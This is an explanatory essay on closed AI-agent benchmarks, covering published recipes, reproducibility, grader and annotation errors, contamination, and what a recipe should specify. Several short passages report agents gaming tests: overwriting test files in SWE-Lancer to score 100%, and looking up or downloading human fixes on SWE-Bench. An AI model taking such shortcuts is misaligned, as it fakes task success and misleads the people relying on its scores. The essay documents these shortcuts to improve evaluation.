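# Benchmark claims for AI agents that outsiders cannot rerun: what a published recipe can and cannot establish

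## What an agent benchmark measures and why some cannot be rerun

A benchmark is a standard test for scoring and comparing AI systems. Many benchmarks for language models are lists of questions with known answers, and anyone who has the list can repeat the test. Developers now also test *agents*, which are language models that complete tasks by acting over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent needs somewhere to act, so its benchmark has to include a working computer system as well as questions. Some owners cannot or will not release these systems. A *closed benchmark* is one whose environment, tasks or grader outsiders cannot obtain. Its owners often publish a *recipe* instead, which describes how they built the benchmark and how they ran and scored agents on it. Anyone who reads or reports a score from a closed benchmark has to work out how much the recipe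 proves.

### One run, from task to score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics. This definition omits most of what is needed to run an agent benchmark.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the office work of an AI startup into a test. The startup has more than 100 employees, who send an agent requests and files through a workplace chat platform and expect finished documents in return. Each task is one such request, rewritten as a single message, plus the files the agent needs. The tasks together form the *task set*.

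A control program starts a run by copying a task's files into a sandbox, an isolated workspace that keeps nothing from earlier runs. This workspace, with its files and software, is the *environment*. The control program then starts the *harness* (some papers call it a scaffold), the program that gives the model prompts, tools and limits. The harness sends the request to the *model*, which replies with an action, such as a command to open a spreadsheet. The harness carries out the command and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or hits a limit. The agent must leave its finished files in a set folder. The control program collects them and saves a *run record* of the agent's actions, time and cost.

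The *grader* in EnterpriseClawBench has two layers. Fixed rules check whether the right files exist, whether they open, and whether they contain leftovers such as error messages or unfilled placeholders. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judges quality on five dimensions, including accuracy and practical usefulness. It reads text directly and views slides, spreadsheets and PDFs as images.

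This grader makes errors of its own. Zhong and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 24 text outputs and 24 visual ones. On text, the rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). On visual outputs the correlation was −0.26, so the grader tended, if anything, to reverse the human ranking. Neither figure is precise with so few outputs, but the visual part of the score clearly deserves less trust.

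The last part is the rule that combines many results into one number, and a change of rule can move a score while the agent's behavior stays the same. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *RIEMANN-BENCH*, ran each model 100 times on each of 25 research-level mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter and a search tool at its disposal. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n runs on a problem are correct, then

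pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-run samples that contain no correct run. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. Suppose an agent solves three of the 25 problems in half of its runs and never solves the others. Its average pass@1 is then 6%, but its average pass@100 is 12%, because one success in 100 runs is enough. Garre and colleagues report pass@1, and the best models they tested reached 6%.

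A score therefore reflects the whole arrangement, not only the model. In EnterpriseClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses (Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw) and 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. The run records suggest that Hermes scored lower because it more often blocked the model's commands behind approval checks, or cut a long run short before the agent had written its files, which left some runs with nothing to grade. The task set also affects the score. In DeepAgents, the same model scored 0.749 on the full set of 852 tasks, well above its score on the 120 hand-checked tasks used for the main leaderboard. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, finds similar choices at every stage of the process and concludes that any two scores are hard to compare.

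### Why an environment is harder to share than a list of questions

Unlike a list of questions, which fits in a text file, an environment is software that has to behave the same way every time, and it holds data that the agent may or may not look for. For example, *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test for agents that handle construction finance, has an environment that includes 35 mock business applications. Each task starts in a fresh copy of the environment. The benchmark supplies its own clock, because with a real one the answer to a question about overdue invoices, for instance, would change from day to day. It also fixes its random numbers in advance. The agent has no live network connection, so where a task needs an outside service, the environment serves saved responses. A task enters the benchmark only if its reference solution gets full marks from the grader.

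An outsider who wants to repeat one result needs the same version of all of this, and papers seldom specify the version. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose about their evaluations. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for four older question-list benchmarks, though the averages are rough because a single auditor did the scoring. None of the eight fully specified its harness and environment, mainly because the papers identified the packaged software by a tag, which a maintainer can later move to a different package. A fingerprint of the contents would always identify the same package. Without one, even an open benchmark can become impossible to rerun exactly. The model can also change or become unavailable, because companies update and retire the models they offer online.

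Size and legal limits can also make a benchmark hard to rerun. Bentham and Srikumar (2026) note in *InfiniteScienceGym* that large scientific data collections are costly to distribute and subject to legal restrictions. They instead share a generator that uses a number, called a seed, to produce a complete research folder with data files and questions with known answers. The same seed always produces the same folder. This works because the data are synthetic, so the method cannot reproduce a real company's records.

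A benchmark built from real material may also be only partly releasable. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) covers 9,740 "skills", packages of instructions that extend an agent, most of them malicious. The public version includes the exact text of all but five, whose originals contain login credentials. The full packages remain subject to their original publishers' terms.

### Reasons for withholding

Outsiders cannot rerun EnterpriseClawBench because its tasks contain confidential conversations, attachments and business documents. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from workplace sessions that ran from March to May 2026. They kept 852 after dropping candidates with missing files, a dependence on the live internet or other faults. Heavier redaction would not easily make the tasks safe to release, since a task about a company's own sales figures loses its point without them. Zhong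 and colleagues therefore release none of the data, but they offer their construction and evaluation protocol for others to reuse. They say any organization that reuses it should obtain authorization, restrict access and keep records of what it redacted.

Surge AI, the company that owns Riemann-Bench, keeps the problems private to prevent *contamination*, not to protect corporate secrets. Contamination happens when test material, or a close copy of it, reaches a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer that it should have worked out. Garre and colleagues argue that even indirect exposure compromises a test, and they ask AI laboratories to submit models through a controlled evaluation service. The worry is reasonable for a benchmark this small, because one memorized problem could raise a score by as much as four percentage points, and the best score was six percent. However,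 Garre and colleagues reached the models through their developers' online interfaces, which sent the problem texts to the companies whose models were being tested. Keeping the problems private therefore prevents public leaks but still relies on those companies not to train on what they receive.

Other owners withhold only part of a benchmark for the same reason. CFAgentBench publishes 711 tasks and keeps 303 private for remote scoring. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, withholds its simulator and graders. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which grades financial models that agents build in spreadsheets, holds back about 600 workbooks for fresh tasks, on the assumption that anything published will end up in training data.

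Commercial advantage is harder to document as a reason for withholding material, because an owner with a commercial motive can usually cite confidentiality as well. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) gives the commercial reason most plainly, though for an agent rather than a benchmark. It withholds the agent's source code and some of its settings because the system is "currently proprietary", although the developers tested it under the rules of an outside benchmark and report external validation of the results. An outsider who has the whole test still cannot repeat a score without the agent that earned it. In *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (2026), the company withholds the system's code as proprietary and also withholds the test cases because they come from real product plans.

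### How much rests on closed tests

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is the nearest thing to a census, covering the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers featured when they announced 139 models in 2025. It records whether each model was open or closed, but does not count how many of the benchmarks were open or closed.

Baack and colleagues report two other related numbers, but neither measures the share of closed tests. Only one developer used each of 146 benchmarks (63.2%), so most of the tests had no featured score from a rival to compare. Developers also scored their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly made, including 10 that OpenAI made and featured. But a benchmark with a single user may be open to all, and so may one made by a developer. OpenAI made SimpleQA, for example, and released it to everyone.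 The trend toward agents is clearer, since all 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues class as tests of strategic planning, one of their agent categories, date from 2025. The tests that are hardest to share are therefore among the newest in the announcements.

### Repeating, reproducing and rebuilding

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results have passed certain checks, and its definitions are a common reference point. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines repeatability, and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current meanings of reproducibility and replicability. "Artifacts" are things like software, scripts and data.

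| ACM term | Who measures | With what | For an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The same setup | The owner runs the agent again and gets a matching score |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The first team's artifacts | An outsider gets a matching score with the owner's tasks, environment and grader |
| Replicability | A different team | Artifacts it developed independently | An outsider gets a matching score with a setup of its own |

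A rerun's score can match the published one without being identical. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. This tolerance matters for agents because they rarely act the same way twice.

In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other sciences, but usage still varies between fields. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who work on social science, use "reproducing" a result to mean writing new code from a paper's description of its methods and applying it to the original data. That case falls between ACM's two definitions. Narrower terms are therefore safer for closed benchmarks.

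An *exact rerun* means running the same agent on the same tasks, environment and grader to check the reported number. Recalculating the number from saved results is a weaker check, because it can expose an arithmetic mistake but not a faulty grader. For example, the files published with *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of what coding agents omit from their reports, let anyone recompute its main figure from stored judgments. The study describes this as "not an independent rerun of the original measurement".

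A *rebuild* is a new benchmark made by following the recipe with different tasks or data. It resembles ACM's replicability, except that it produces a new measurement instead of aiming at the same one. If a second company applied the EnterpriseClawBench protocol to its own chat records, it would get different requests and files. The top pairing in the original, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, scored 0.663. That pairing's score at the second company could neither confirm nor refute the original figure, whether it was 0.66 or 0.55.

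*Recipe-level reproducibility* means that others can follow the recipe to build an equivalent test but cannot check the original score. Papers have no settled name for it. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, use the term "methodological reproducibility" and describe their aim as "structural and methodological". The paper on client-side coding uses "conceptual replication". *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) uses the stronger phrase "independently reproducible" for its method, scoring programs and decision framework. But the questions, the agent and the data warehouse stay inside one company, so no outsider can reproduce the scores.

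## Which parts of a benchmark claim a recipe can support

An announcement of a benchmark score usually makes several claims, and a recipe supports some of them far better than others. Suppose a company has a closed benchmark of 200 office tasks and runs two agents on it, one run per task. Agent A gets 124 tasks right (62%) and agent B gets 110 (55%). The company publishes both scores and a recipe.

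### Five claims in one announcement

Readers could take any of these claims from the announcement:

1. The score itself: agent A completed 124 of the 200 tasks.
2. The score gap: A beats B by seven percentage points on this benchmark.
3. The effect of one design choice: a single part of the agent or its harness, such as a search tool, raised the score.
4. The usefulness of the method elsewhere: another company could follow the recipe and get a test that separates good agents from bad ones.
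5. Performance in real work: A would complete about 62% of the requests that office staff actually send.

Each claim can be wrong while others are right. If the grader wrongly passed the same ten tasks for both agents, both scores would be five points too high, but the gap between them would still be correct. A counting error would make the score wrong but leave the method just as useful.

Some announcements give only the score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of the GPT-5.5 launch, in which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it had checked the tasks, so readers have only its word for both scores and the 4.6-point gap between them.

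An owner can offer more than this without releasing everything. It can publish run records, or at least the result of each task. It can release a *sibling environment*, made by the same generator with different contents. For *Argo-Bench*, the developers simulated a food delivery company twice, released the data warehouse from one simulation, and took their scores from the other, where every customer, courier and restaurant record has a different identifier. An owner can also allow an *outside run*, in which an independent tester runs the agents on the closed benchmark. The table compares what each kind of evidence contributes.

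| Evidence | Score itself | Score gap | One design choice | Method elsewhere | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | Owner's word | Owner's word | Owner's word | None | None |
| Recipe | Explains the number, cannot confirm it | Shows whether both agents had the same conditions | Shows whether anything else changed; others can test the effect on their own tasks | Strong: others can try it | Shows how far the tasks resemble the work |
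| Run records | Good if complete and genuine: outsiders can recount and often regrade | Good: outsiders can compare task by task | Good: outsiders can see where behavior changed | Some: typical failures become visible | Some: experts can judge the finished work |
| Sibling environment | Weak: a similar score is only indirect support | Moderate: the gap may recur | Moderate: the effect may recur | Strong for the generator, which has produced a second test | Little beyond the recipe |
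| Outside run | Strong for the count, weaker for the grading | Strong, with the same limit | Strong if the tester changes only that part | Little | Little |
| Full release | Strongest: exact rerun and inspection | Strongest | Strongest: anyone can vary the part | Strong: others can adapt the original | Partial: needs evidence from real work as well |

### What the recipe adds to each claim

A recipe is most useful for judging a score gap when it shows that the comparison was unfair. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran both models in one plain harness that gives the model only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, so GPT-5.4 went from leading by 4.3 points to trailing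 by 6.2. Good recipes for the two original scores would have shown that the developers used different harnesses, but not which model would score higher in a shared one.

A claim about one design choice is easier to apply elsewhere than a score, because other people can test it on their own tasks. If one company finds that a particular harness cut off long runs, for example, a second company can check for the same problem. A recipe can make such an effect testable, but it doesn't establish how large the effect will be elsewhere, which may vary from case to case. When CAIS moved GPT-5.4 from the plain harness to OpenAI's Codex harness, the score rose by 4.2 points, while the same move raised the score of the model's "nano" version by 14.7 points.

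A published recipe best supports the claim that a benchmark's method is useful. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes CursorBench, a private benchmark at the company behind the Cursor code editor. Its developers trace finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives them a real request paired with a working solution. Any company with similar logs could use this method, and it would be worth using even if every CursorBench score were wrong.

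The hardest claim to support is that a benchmark score reflects how well an agent does real work, and even full release does not settle it. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 coding tasks from open-source projects, graded by automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of those rejections could reflect inconsistent reviewing, so METR also had the maintainers review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate.

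METR does not treat this as a limit on what agents can do, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025. But the missing evidence came from maintainers' judgments, which a more detailed description of the benchmark could not have supplied. Jain reports the right kind of evidence for CursorBench, whose rankings agree with measures of how well developers do with each model in the live product. Those measures are private too, so outsiders cannot check that they agree.

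### Why a recipe leaves the number open

The recipe in the invented example describes how the company built its tasks, ran its agents and graded the results. At least four different sequences of events could have produced the 62%, and the recipe is consistent with all of them.

The report may be accurate. The company may also have made a mistake. If a bug in the grader passed 14 of A's runs that had produced nothing usable, A's true count would be 110, the same as B's. Or the company may have run the whole benchmark several times and published A's best result. If A had a 58% chance of success on every task, its best score from five passes through the benchmark would average about 62%. The increase would be smaller if A reliably passed some tasks and reliably failed others. It is also possible that someone made the number up.

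Better reporting can make it harder to publish only the best result. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends complete logs and results from several random seeds and prompt variants instead of "cherry-picking" the best run. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study power grids, counts a result as reproducible when repeated independent runs give statistically stable scores, and its case studies use ten runs each. A company that followed these rules would have to publish several results as well as describe its procedure, but readers who could not rerun the agent would still have to trust that the company had left no results out.

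A detailed recipe is some evidence of a company's honesty, but weak evidence about any particular score. A careless or dishonest company would be less likely to write one, because a recipe exposes the company to criticism and can be inconsistent with its own numbers. Even so, a careful team can describe its method truthfully and still have a bug in its grader, and someone who wanted to invent a score could attach it to a good method.

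### How much a successful rebuild should change belief

A successful rebuild by a second company gives better evidence than the recipe's wording. It is much better evidence for the method than for the original score, and Bayes' rule shows why. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

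P(H) is the probability assigned to the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The figures below are illustrative.

Let H be the hypothesis that the company's method works, in the sense that it yields tests that separate strong agents from weak ones. A reader starts at 0.50. A rebuild would succeed with probability 0.8 if the method works, and with probability 0.3 if it does not, perhaps because the second team quietly repaired the recipe's faults. The rebuild succeeds. The new belief is

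(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Now let H be the hypothesis that A's score of 62% was right. The second company used different tasks, so its success hardly depends on whether the first company counted correctly or picked its best run. Suppose the rebuild would succeed with probability 0.6 if the score was right and 0.5 if it was wrong. The small difference allows for the chance that a bad grading method spoiled both the original score and the rebuild. The new belief is

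(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

How much a successful rebuild supports a claim depends on the ratio between the two chances of success, which is about 2.7 for the method and 1.2 for the score. At 1.2 per rebuild, a reader would need six independent successes to raise belief in the score above 0.73, the level the method reached after one. Real rebuilds would not be fully independent, because they would all inherit any fault in the recipe.

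On the same figures, a failed rebuild would also affect the two beliefs unequally, cutting belief in the method from 0.50 to 0.22 but belief in the score only to 0.44. The first company can always answer that its own tasks were different.

The ratio of 1.2 depends on the figures chosen, and a reader could reasonably argue for a higher one if the second company reused the original grading software and found it reliable. But only evidence that depends on what happened in the original runs, such as run records or outside runs, could raise the ratio a lot. Even pass-or-fail results for each task would help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has 67,000 such results, covering 134 agents on 500 tasks. With similar data for the invented benchmark, an outsider could check the count of 124 and see whether A had passed everything B passed plus 14 more tasks, or whether the two agents had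 passed largely different tasks.

### Errors that only inspection finds

Checking a recipe on paper would miss some faults, because they are in individual tasks and answers. Two widely used benchmarks for database agents, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, ask an agent to turn a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader compares the query's results with those of a "gold" query that a human wrote. Both benchmarks had respectable recipes. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently and an expert then reviewed the result. Spider's team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second, which would suggest that few errors remained.

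Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the benchmarks' reference answers, known as gold queries. An AI agent first tested each query against the database and reported possible faults. Two researchers then independently reviewed every flagged example, and the team looked for the same faults elsewhere. They judged 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) wrong in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. One Spider query, meant to find weather within five kilometers of a point, gave the latitude and longitude in the wrong order. The answer to a BIRD question about grades 1 through 12 included kindergarten.

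"Wrong" includes questions too ambiguous to have one right answer. The 62.8% describes an earlier version of Spider, because its team updated the gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy. The audit covered only 121 of Spider's 547 questions. The gold queries for the other 426 were not public, so nobody outside the Spider team could tell whether they were any better.

Errors on this scale can change how agents rank as well as how they score. Jin and Zhu took a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Others moved by as many as nine places in either direction. The correlation between the rankings on the two versions was only 0.32. With 100 questions, some of these moves reflect small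 differences between closely matched agents. But the uncorrected sample ranked the agents much as the full development set did (a correlation of 0.85), so an unrepresentative sample probably doesn't explain most of the change.

The errors did not cancel out, because agents differ in how often they repeat the annotators' mistakes. Many of the gold queries that Jin and Zhu corrected counted duplicates where they should have counted distinct items. CHESS often got this right and lost marks for it, while another agent gained marks by repeating the annotators' mistake. In the invented example, the gap of 14 tasks between A and B could arise in the same way, and readers could not detect this from the recipe.

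OpenAI found comparable faults in SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 as a cleaner version of an earlier benchmark. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI had kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. The company had audited 138 of the tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

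The most common fault was tests that required details the task never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. A recipe would have accurately described the grader as "the project's own tests", giving readers no reason to object.

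Graders can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or could not pass even with it, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. On the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because those requests were impossible and the grader checked only that the agent had changed nothing. At that rate, a do-nothing agent would pass 76 of the 200 tasks in the invented benchmark. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files.

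Run records sometimes expose this kind of shortcut when the task files do not. CAIS found from its logs that agents on SWE-Bench Pro could look up the human fix in the project's saved history or download it from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked the main download sites. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for Epoch's runs of that older benchmark, in which it deletes all history after the date of each problem and allows no network access. With its own fixes in place, CAIS reran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness and got 54.7%, three points below the reported score. The blocked shortcuts, differences in computing setup or chance could each explain the difference, and outsiders can investigate further because the tasks are public.

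### The contamination reply

Owners of closed benchmarks object that open release brings contamination, and the same OpenAI analysis supports them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each SWE-bench Verified task to check what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed recall of the software's release notes, which described a setting that the tests required but the problem never mentioned.

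Contamination and faulty tests therefore made each other worse. A model trained on the answer could supply details that the tests required but the task didn't state, while an equally capable model without that training would fail. Jain gives contamination as one reason to draw CursorBench tasks from private code, and OpenAI also called for more privately written benchmarks.

This is a good argument for keeping tasks out of training data. It does not make a closed score more credible, because private tasks can also have faulty tests, and fewer people can notice them. OpenAI's next recommendation to developers, SWE-Bench Pro, shows how easily that could happen. The best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review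 judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the share at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. OpenAI could find such faults because it had the tasks and tests. However, as Ganhotra points out, it did not publish its verdict on each task, so other people cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

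Ganhotra proposes that every score, including those from companies' internal benchmarks, come with an audit trail. The trail would cover what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the owner did to limit leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A closed benchmark's owner could provide most of this without releasing any tasks, but readers would have to trust the audit instead of the score.

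Releasing part of a benchmark gives outsiders something to inspect while keeping the scored material out of training data. *CFAgentBench* keeps the answers to its private tasks on its owner's servers, but anyone can examine the public tasks for faults that the private ones may share. The public and private worlds of *Argo-Bench* are more closely matched, since the same simulator produced both. If an outsider found that the public world's accounts did not add up, they would have good reason to doubt the private world too. They still could not find a mistake confined to one private answer key.

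## What a recipe has to contain

An outsider following a recipe has to guess any detail it leaves out, and one wrong guess can change a score by more than the usual difference between rival agents. The details below are in the order someone rebuilding a benchmark would need them.

### Where the tasks came from

Authors should state where they found their tasks, how many candidates they began with, what they removed and who checked the rest. Without this information, an outsider cannot collect a similar set of tasks or tell whether the filtering helped a particular agent. For example, a team that dropped every task its own agent found confusing would raise that agent's score even if each remaining task was fair.

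A recipe needs more than a general description of the tasks, because tasks that sound similar can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models in one harness built at Amazon Web Services. Claude Opus 5.0 solved 96.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 79.5% in SWE-Bench Pro and 72.6% in Deep-SWE, whose tasks need larger repairs. The phrase "software engineering tasks" would describe all three benchmarks equally well. A measure of difficulty is more useful, such as the estimate in Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified that a human engineer could fix most of its problems in less than an hour.

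### The environment

A recipe should identify the exact version of each piece of software, preferably by a fingerprint of its contents, and describe the data the agent starts with. Some environments use a language model to play a customer or a colleague. According to Epoch AI, the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on scores, so the recipe should name it.

Rules about what the agent can access are just as important. Cursor, the code-editor company, hid each project's saved history and restricted internet access on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Without these restrictions, Opus had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. The gap between the two models also grew with the restrictions, from 12.4 to 19.0 percentage points, so readers need to know the access rules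 to interpret either the scores or the comparison. Gupta and colleagues found a smaller effect, of up to 6.9%, from the saved history alone.

Environments change, so each score needs a version number. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to its setup for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the environment and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It reran the most important models and now leaves older results out of its default chart. Without the log, a reader could mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

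### The harness

A recipe has to describe the harness especially fully, giving the complete prompts, the definition of every tool, and what the program does when an output is too long, a command fails or the model stops early. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It found the effect strongest in weaker models. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports, for example, that six model variants solved an average of 2.14% of tasks in the least successful harness and 9.27% in the most successful one.

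The wording of one instruction can matter. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a numerical target, such as "make 50+ tool calls", which pushed them to test ideas instead of reasoning at length. Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often made empty calls until they reached the target, and did better when simply told to use tools as much as possible. An outsider who knew only that the prompt encouraged tool use could easily choose the wrong version.

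### The model and its settings

A recipe should give the model's exact version and the dates of the runs, because companies can change a model without renaming it. It should also give settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tests three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, each at two temperatures and in two harnesses, with ten runs of every combination. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperatures. An outsider who has to guess the temperature therefore cannot know whether a wrong guess would change the score.

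How an evaluator connects to a model can also change its score. Many evaluators reach models through other companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that some of these servers returned errors or cut answers short. One server never received the setting that controls how much a model reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

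### Time, memory and cost limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents complete through a command line. Its makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but evaluators enforce these amounts differently. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested how much this matters by running the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels. The score was six points higher with no cap than at the strictest level, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount.

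Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, crashes fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points because agents could use methods that need more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis software. Under a tight limit, the run crashes during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors methods that need little memory, and if a recipe omits the limit, readers can't be sure what the benchmark measures.

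Anthropic recommends specifying two resource amounts for each task, the amount the system guarantees and the amount at which it stops the run. It also says readers should be skeptical of leads below three points until evaluators document and match their setups. The effect of resources on scores varies between benchmarks, however. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

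Resource limits also affect some models more than others. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by roughly 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained 9.2 points and the smaller Haiku 4.5 gained only 1.8. The recipe should also include any limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the actual cost of the runs. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or from more spending.

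### The grader

If fixed tests grade the agent's work, outsiders need the tests or a precise description of what they check. If a model grades it, outsiders need the model's exact version, its full prompt and the rules for partial credit.

*GameRecreationBench* (2026), which asks agents to play video games and then recreate them, compared two judges. The first, a model, judged 700 recreations from video. The second gave higher scores, mostly by awarding points where the first had given none, but the two judges' scores for each game had a correlation of 0.98, and the study's comparisons stayed the same. An outsider who used the second judge would therefore have reproduced the comparisons but not the scores. Other judges may be less consistent; for example, the one in EnterpriseClawBench tended to reverse the human ranking of visual work.

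### Repeated runs, exclusions and the final number

A score from one run of a benchmark depends partly on luck. In each setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Variation remained even at temperature 0, which in theory removes chance from the model's choices. A small early difference can decide the result. In one coding task, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from the same state.

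The recipe therefore has to include the number of runs. A standard formula shows how many an evaluator needs to compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of complete runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run, and δ is the true difference between the agents. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

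Authors should also list the tasks they left out. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its system. It publishes its reasons, and it estimates that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI left out 23 tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If an agent scored 80% on the remaining 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9%, depending on how it would have done on the missing tasks.

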